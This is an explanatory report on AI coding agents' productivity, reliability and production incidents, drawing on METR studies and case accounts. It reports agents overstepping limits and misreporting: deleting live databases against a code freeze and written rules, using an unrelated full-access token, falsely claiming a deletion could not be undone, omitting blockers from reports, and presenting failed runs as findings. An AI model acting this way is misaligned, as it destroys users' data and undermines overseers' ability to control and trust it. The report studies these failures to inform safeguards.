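The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having larger teams. It doesn't correct the result if the Cursor companies were already growing faster or changed their habits at the same time. The full dataset covers about 1,000 organizations, but LeadDev reports that the 39 percent comes from comparing 24 companies with 8. With only eight in the comparison group, one or two unusual companies could change the result considerably. The data also came from Cursor's platform.

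Some of the extra merges may also come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since an agent makes each piece quick to produce. The stable revert rate is reassuring about obvious failures, but less so about how easy the code is to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted agents with matched projects and found that adoption was followed by a rise of roughly 18 percent in warnings from automated code checks. A company wouldn't normally revert a change because of such a warning, but later work can become harder as warnings accumulate.

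### METR's trials of developers' speed

None of these counts includes the time people spent prompting, reviewing and repairing. METR measured that time directly in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

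The developers in METR's trial spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* It adds that 44 percent of them had never used Cursor, the tool most of them chose. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and directed the models step by step. The gap between what they believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust companies' estimates of time saved, including OpenAI's estimate of one tenth.

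METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results for more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

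Both of the later ranges include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than it measured, because so many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

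This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take two hours each with or without AI, and the other five take ten hours each by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will show no effect.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred some developers. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the data and estimates a 20 percent speedup under assumptions chosen to favor AI, compared with about 6 percent in METR's overall estimate. Reanalysis cannot account for tasks that developers never submitted.

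The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

METR has also tried to estimate time savings without a control group. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, partly because people also do work that the agent doesn't speed up.

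METR's results and Sarkar's can both be true. A developer who takes six hours to finish a task with an agent, rather than five without one, is slower on that task. But if two agents work side by side, the developer finishes two tasks in those six hours. A company would then merge more pull requests even though each took longer. That requires enough people to review them, as Toub's colleagues found after his flight.

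### What a well-prepared codebase supplies

When Microsoft first let the Copilot agent work on dotnet/runtime, a firewall blocked files it needed to build the program and it had no build instructions, so it proposed code it could neither compile nor test. Maintainers merged 38.1 percent of its pull requests from before the first fixes to this setup and 69 percent of the later ones. Toub concludes that preparation mattered more than the model. However, the early figure covers at most two dozen pull requests, and over the following months the models improved and the maintainers learned which tasks to assign, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An agent that can't run its code is still clearly at a disadvantage.

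An *isolated environment* lets an agent run code without endangering customers. Stripe gives each agent its own machine, which is ready in ten seconds with the codebase loaded and has no access to real customer data or production services. Stripe can let the agent run commands without asking permission each time because any damage is normally limited to that machine, which is easy to replace.

*Fast builds and checks* let the agent find a mistake while it is still working. At Stripe, a first set of style checks takes less than five seconds. A server then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt before an engineer takes over. Stripe set this limit because each round costs money and further attempts bring diminishing returns. A company whose tests take all night would get far fewer useful attempts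 from the same agent.

*Written conventions* give an agent some of what an experienced colleague would know. In dotnet/runtime, the agent kept writing tests that checked the exact wording of error messages until the maintainers wrote down the rule against it. The rule exists because users in other countries may see a translation. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites a study by Kumar and colleagues of 19 developers using Cursor, in which the main obstacle was the agent's lack of this kind of unwritten knowledge.

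Shorter instructions can work better than longer ones. OpenAI's team first put all its instructions in one large file, which took up context the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and turned the most important rules into automatic checks whose error messages explain how to fix the code.

Tests record which behavior people intended. One issue in dotnet/runtime proposed making the text-search engine reject an odd-looking pattern. The agent made the change cleanly, but had to alter existing tests to make them pass. When Toub saw which tests had changed, he realized that the developers had allowed the pattern on purpose, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. Without those tests, the change would have looked like a good fix.

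Microsoft's maintainers did not consistently merge a larger share of the agent's pull requests in newer codebases. They merged 77.3 percent in a project that began in 2025 and 67.9 percent in dotnet/runtime, but 74.7 percent in Roslyn, a compiler project with decades of history, and 64.8 percent in Aspire, which dates from 2023. All of these projects have professional maintainers and automated tests, so the comparison can't show how an agent would do in a neglected codebase.

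In a neglected codebase, there may be nothing to alert the agent or the reviewer to a requirement like the online shop's case-sensitive referral codes. If no test covers the requirement and only one engineer remembers it, a better agent alone won't solve the problem, because the information isn't in the codebase.

The shop could ask the agent to write the missing tests first. Testing was one of the agent's best categories in dotnet/runtime, with a merge rate of 75.6 percent. But Toub warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat a program's existing faults as correct. It might run the shop's faulty checkout, see that "spring10" fails, and add a test requiring it to fail. An engineer who later fixed the discount bug would break that test and might think the correct fix was a mistake. Someone who knows how the shop is supposed to work has to check those tests before anyone relies on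 them.

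## How task length and reliability limit unattended work

An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if someone reviews its work and discards the failures. When an agent works unattended, its failures reach customers. Whether a company can let an agent work unattended depends on how often the agent succeeds on tickets of a given size and how much damage a failure does.

### METR's time horizon

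METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of how success varies with task length. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records their times. It then runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve relating success rate to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

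*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the paper estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

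Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and clearly specified, with results that software can score. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they start without knowing the code, like a new hire or a freelancer. The engineer who wrote the online shop's checkout might fix the discount bug in 20 minutes, while a freelancer might need three hours, mostly to read the code, so the ticket is a three-hour task on METR's scale. A manager who takes "27 hours" to mean 27 hours of work by the shop's own engineers will expect too much of the agent.

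The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

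### Horizons at higher success rates

Few companies would let an agent merge changes on its own if half of them were wrong. A more useful figure is the length of task at which the agent succeeds 90 or 99 percent of the time, and that length is far shorter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula for the curve, which can be written as:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

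Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only a little over an hour. Those two figures give a *b* of about 0.58, from which the rest of the curve follows:

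| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.6 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | METR |
| 80% | A little over 1 hour | METR |
| 90% | About 16 minutes | Calculated from the formula |
| 99% | About 16 seconds | Calculated from the formula |

The last two rows are rough estimates. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The formula also fits easy tasks poorly. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80 percent horizon rose to over 2 hours. The 90 percent horizon would then be about 50 minutes instead of 16.

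Either way, the headline time horizon is many times longer than the tasks an agent can do reliably. Agents also occasionally fail on trivial tasks, so a company can't assume that a small ticket is safe to leave unattended.

### Ten tickets in a row

A long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work through a long queue. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a queue of 27 one-hour tickets is not a 27-hour task. The agent has to succeed on each ticket. If it has a 90 percent chance on each one, and the results are independent, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is:

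0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent

| Success per ticket | Ten in a row succeed | A hundred in a row succeed | Average failures per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically never | 50 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always completes a third of its tickets, never completes another third, and has even odds on the rest, a second try raises its success rate from 50 to about 58 percent. If it had even odds on every ticket and each attempt were independent, a second try would raise the rate to 75 percent. Either gain requires a check that can tell a good result from a bad one.

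Related tickets can also fail together. Suppose the shop's agent mishandles tickets involving referral codes. It might go three months without a fault because no such ticket comes up, then produce five bad changes in the week that marketing relaunches the referral program. The average is the same as if the failures were spread out, but the first three months would have given the shop false confidence.

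The kind of failure matters too. An agent that reports it couldn't find the bug does the shop very little harm. In horizon measurements, that still counts as a failure, just like a patch that passes every check but gives away staff discounts. For unattended work, the important number is how often the agent delivers a faulty change that looks finished.

### When human review pays

Let *p* now be the share of an agent's finished changes that are sound, and *L* the average loss when a faulty one reaches production. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* per ticket. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the faulty changes, review prevents a loss of up to:

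*c* × (1 − *p*) × *L*

Suppose 95 percent of changes are sound and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the faulty ones. Review is then worth up to $150 per ticket if a fault costs $5,000 on average, and up to $15,000 if it costs $500,000:

0.6 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $150

0.6 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $15,000

A review that costs $100 of an engineer's time is worth doing when the average loss is above about $3,300. Courts weigh similar quantities when they decide whether someone was careless.

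As agents improve, review first stops being worthwhile on tickets where a mistake costs little. If the share of sound changes rises from 95 to 99 percent, the value of review falls to $30 in the first case and $3,000 in the second, so a $100 review is worthwhile only in the second. That supports a policy like Vercel's, under which an agent merges low-risk changes and people review anything that touches payments.

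The calculation leaves out the cost of redoing the work after a reviewer catches a fault, and the cost of refusing good changes, which happens often if METR's maintainers are typical. It also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch cheap and expensive faults. Suppose that of every 100 faults, 95 cost $1,000 each and 5 cost $81,000 each. The average is still $5,000, but if the reviewer catches 60 of the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones, review is worth only $30 per ticket instead of $150. Something like this could happen in the shop, where a reviewer would probably notice a broken page more readily than the referral-code error.

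The inputs should also describe the faults that remain after automated checks. If an AI reviewer has already removed half of the faults, human review is worth half as much, or less if the remaining faults are harder to spot. *L* should include customers' losses, because a company that counts only its own will review less than its customers would want.

Companies will find *p* hard to estimate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of agents' merged changes needed repair within 30 days, which is close to the 5 percent in the example. But that figure covers only changes that maintainers chose to merge, so the fault rate across all the agents' changes would probably be higher.

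### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether agents can meet an employer's standard without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100 percent meant it could hand the task over to AI.

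In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues consider that a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

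One of the faults would be dangerous in unattended work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The agent mistook the missing answers for evidence of what the models could do and presented them as a key finding. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

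Models also made errors of judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information in a chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent approve its own changes.

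No model passed any task, but that result somewhat overstates the models' weakness because the test excluded work that a model could already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Most software tickets don't involve designing a chart or choosing a research question, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The scores therefore can't be used as a success rate for tickets. The token-budget mistake is more relevant, because diagnosing a bug requires the same skill. An agent that sees half the checkout tests time out has to work out whether the checkout is slow or the test server is overloaded. If it guesses wrong, it may rewrite working code. The results also show, as FrontierCode does for code, that work can meet most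 criteria and still be unacceptable.

### Whether progress will close the gap

If current trends hold, agents could become reliable on ordinary tickets fairly soon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 percent horizon. In its formula, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 2ᵇ. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent raises the odds from 9 successes per failure to 99, an elevenfold increase. With the *b* of 0.58 calculated for Opus 4.6, that takes about six doublings, or 21 months at the current pace. With the steeper curve from METR's altered data, it takes about 13 months.

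Agents have also improved at less tidy work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, well enough for a paying client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 percent at the benchmark's release to 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company's system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely heavily on METR's estimate that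 Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

The opposing argument is that these trends mostly describe tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models on these tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, and researchers can easily turn them into benchmarks. Both would overstate how well models do work that can't be scored automatically. METR has tried to measure that kind of work by asking models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

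Data from inside AI companies also suggest that agents are reliable only on short tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with agents' performance on work assigned by staff at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These results imply that agents could do about 12 minutes' worth of real work at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability, and about 9 minutes' worth at Google. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark horizons were projected from an index of other scores, not measured directly by METR, and staff may have assigned some impossible tasks.

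OpenAI's agents appear able to handle longer tasks if a lower success rate is acceptable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Together with their 12-minute horizon at 80 percent success, this suggests the same slow decline in success with task length that METR found for Opus 4.6. Success also depended on the type of work. The agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The coding tasks are probably closer to a difficult ticket.

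Tickets fall on both sides of this divide. Making "spring10" work again is a checkable task, and rapid progress on such tasks is well established. Noticing that referral codes have since become case-sensitive takes judgment about what the shop intends, and nobody has yet shown comparable reliability on tasks of that kind. A company could reasonably automate checkable tickets much sooner, provided it can tell the two kinds apart in advance, but everyone involved with the discount ticket thought it was checkable.

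A company can also measure reliability on its own tickets while people still review them, but high reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. An agent that fails on 1 percent of tickets has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the company needs about 300 similar consecutive tickets without a failure. To show that the rate is below 5 percent with the same confidence, it needs about 60. Faults that surface months later can invalidate the count, and the company must start again when it switches to a new model.

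## How agents cause failures in running systems

An agent can harm a running system in three ways. It can write *faulty code* that the company later deploys, such as the patch that turned "kT4m" into a staff code. It can take a *direct action* on production, such as deleting a database or making private records public. It can also *misreport* its work, so that people rely on a fix or a test that doesn't exist.

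Tests, code review and merge rules apply to code entering the codebase, but not to commands an agent runs against the live database. A misleading report from an agent does no damage by itself, but it can lead people to skip a check or give up on a recovery.

Most well-documented incidents involve direct actions by agents, partly because owners notice quickly when their data disappears. They show how failures happen but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent with the same access did no harm.

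### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, where people create programs by instructing an agent. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database were on Replit, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data for more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze was only an instruction and did not technically prevent the agent from changing live data.

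The agent then made things worse by wrongly telling Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, which he seems to have believed. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data. Lemkin also accused the agent of faking data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

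Replit's chief executive apologized. Many news reports focused on the agent's own account, which, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, included the phrase "a catastrophic error in judgment" and a statement that it had "panicked". Such statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates them afterwards, when a user asks for an explanation, and they may have little to do with what led it to issue the command.

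### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) is his unusually complete account of losing the site's production database. He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

The move used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

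The deletion then took several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of existing systems and began creating everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed. He asked the agent to find and delete only those.
3. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. He didn't notice.
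4. The agent had been deleting duplicates one by one. It now proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner method, because Terraform had created the duplicates. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10 percent to his bill. AWS found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

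Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the sequence but caused only the duplicates. The serious damage occurred because the agent used the old state file instead of keeping the new one, and ran a command that deletes everything listed in the file. With the new file, the same command would have deleted little besides the duplicates.

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault because he had delegated commands he should have checked and had never fully tested his backups. He was present throughout and saw the agent's stated reason for the last command. Human oversight failed because he judged that command by a plausible explanation instead of a list of what it would delete.

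### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system.

The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The volume turned out to hold production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

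The backups also appeared to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

The two companies agree on the sequence of events but emphasize different causes:

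| | PocketOS's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full access, and nothing warned of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | The programming interface deleted the volume without confirmation | The interface carried out a valid request, as it would for any script |
| The backups | They were in the volume they were meant to protect | Separate disaster backups survived, but the deletion hid the ordinary ones from view |

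Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He concedes that users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but there was no such delay when a program deleted one. Railway has since extended the delay to programs.

Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises protections against destructive commands. PocketOS had added its own written safety rules, and the agent later listed several that it had broken. Its explanation has the same weakness as the one from Replit, but the deletion shows that written rules did not stop the agent. Similarly, an agent at Manji's startup merged two pull requests after being told to take no action.

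Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own agent, which queues destructive changes for the user to review. However, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user reports that the built-in agent deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyze a connection error. This is one user's account, and the thread shows no public reply from Railway. The user later marked the case as solved.

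### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The two sides disagree more about an interruption at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's article, adds that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools received the same permissions as the person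 using them, and that no second person's approval had been required.

They also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the report that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened in another part of Amazon.

The interruption happened because Kiro's role allowed it to delete the environment and Kiro did so. Either a narrower role or a more cautious action by the agent would have prevented it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand, which is true but doesn't rule out the agent as a cause. Calling it user error singles out the cause that Amazon can fix most easily. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know whether an engineer with the same permissions would have been likely to delete a live environment, and the user error explanation leaves that open.

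Both sides have a stake in the explanation. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use among employees. The newspaper relied on unnamed staff. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which makes sense whichever cause one emphasizes.

### Work that an agent wrongly reports as done

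Suppose the agent fixes the code for the discount ticket but can't run the gift-card tests because a file is missing. It describes the fix in its summary and leaves out the tests. The code may be fine, but the engineer who merges it believes someone has checked the gift cards.

OpenAI tests its models for this kind of omission. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, which the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception".

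The website Pickuma relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, notes that the headline gives no basis for comparison. How much a doubling matters depends on the starting rate. If an agent meets an obstacle on 10 percent of tickets and leaves it out of its report in 5 percent of those cases, doubling the omission rate raises the number of misleading reports from 5 to 10 per thousand tickets. If it starts by leaving out half of the obstacles, the number rises from 50 to 100.

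Instructions are a reasonable remedy for omissions, because fewer misleading reports mean less wasted work even if some remain. They are a much weaker defense against an agent deleting a database, because a single lapse can be enough. A company can also avoid relying on the agent's summary by having a separate server run the gift-card tests and block the merge until they pass. A missing file then holds up the change regardless of what the agent reports.

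### What counts as an AI outage

Faulty code is harder to trace than a deletion. In an incident like the one at PocketOS, a log records which account sent the command and when. A bad line of code may have come from an agent, a person who edited the agent's work, or a reviewer who asked for a change, and it can go unnoticed for months.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey, conducted in July and August 2026, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81 percent said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

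The report comes from Undo, which sells debugging software and benefits if companies worry about bugs. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. "Linked to" is weaker than the "causes" in the article's headline, and a company counts the same whether it had one such incident or fifty. Large companies have many incidents, so most of them will report at least one even if AI is rarely involved. Suppose that a company has 20 incidents in six months and that each has an 8 percent chance of a link to AI. The chance of at least one such incident is:

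1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81, or 81 percent

The survey result would therefore be consistent with AI playing a part in one incident in twelve, or in a much larger share. As agents write more of the code, the figure will approach 100 percent even if their code is safer than people's. It would be better to compare incidents per thousand changes made with and without agents at the same company. Honeycomb's finding that incidents rose roughly in proportion to merges is closer to that, though it comes from a single company.

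Two of Undo's other results may be more useful. The leaders said 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and 93 percent of them said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. Managers may not know these things precisely, but both results point to ways a company can lose time during an outage.

One incident at Amazon's online store is hard to classify as caused by AI or not. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (Financial Times, March 2026) reported on a meeting about the store's recent outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool neither wrote the code nor acted on production, but the engineer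 might not have made the mistake without its advice, so a leader could reasonably have answered yes to Undo's question.

#### The Microsoft 365 outage

According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), an outage on November 12, 2026 disrupted Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services in 74 countries. It affected businesses, governments, schools and healthcare providers across two working days. By the next day, Microsoft had said that AI agents were not responsible, according to an ABC News headline.

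Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in the servers that route traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. Reduced capacity from planned maintenance, Teams traffic that had moved to the same servers, and peak North American use together triggered the defect. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The affected servers stopped responding, and the service automatically redirected traffic.

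The defect dated from July and came from a fix that Microsoft had made specifically for these servers, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned. In *Microsoft 365 outage*, Kelly (2026) quotes the executive Charles Lamanna, who attributed the unresponsive servers to "lock contention". This occurs when parts of a program delay one another while waiting for the same resource.

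The outage was far larger than any of the agent incidents, and Microsoft's explanation of it doesn't involve AI. Ordinary software has always failed in this way. AWS blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025, which was also much worse than the Kiro incident.

Even Microsoft's denial leaves some room for interpretation. Saying that no agent was responsible clearly rules out an agent deleting or reconfiguring the servers. It is less clear whether it also means that no AI tool helped to write the July fix. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports the denial more broadly, as a statement that AI did not cause the outage. The same few incidents can produce quite different totals depending on which definition a researcher chooses:

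| Incident | Linked to AI tools? | Did an agent act on production? | Did AI write the faulty code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | No, the harm came from a command |
| Kiro | Yes | Yes | No, the harm came from a deletion |
| Amazon's store | Yes, one outage | No, an engineer did | No, according to Amazon |
| Microsoft 365 | No, according to Microsoft | No, according to Microsoft | Unclear from the denial about agents |

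### Agents that respond to outages

Some engineers want agents to try to repair live systems first and call a person only when they get stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases but worries about the unusual incident in which an agent doesn't recognize that it is stuck. It tries a repair, makes the problem worse and tries again. The people who step in must then understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes.

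This is a forecast, but parts of it have already happened. At DataTalks.Club, the final deletion was an attempt to clean up an earlier mistake. At PocketOS, the agent was trying to fix a credential problem. The slow recovery at Microsoft shows that a system that keeps reacting to its own failure can be hard to restore, even without an agent involved.

A company can limit the risk by letting the agent take only actions that are easy to reverse, such as turning off a feature flag, and by capping its attempts. Stripe gives its agents only one more try when tests fail, mainly to save money. In an outage, a similar limit would also leave the next engineer with fewer changes to sort through.

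### Which safeguards would have helped

The safeguards that would have prevented the deletions are older than coding agents. One is *least privilege*, which means giving each account only the permissions it needs for its task. A token that could only change web addresses would have saved PocketOS's data. In the discount example, the agent needs to read the code and run tests on a copy of the shop, so its account should not have access to the customer database.

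*Separate environments* keep test systems apart from production. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its token worked in both staging and production, so the separation did not protect production. At DataTalks.Club, a separate Terraform setup for the new website would have kept the course platform off the list of resources to delete.

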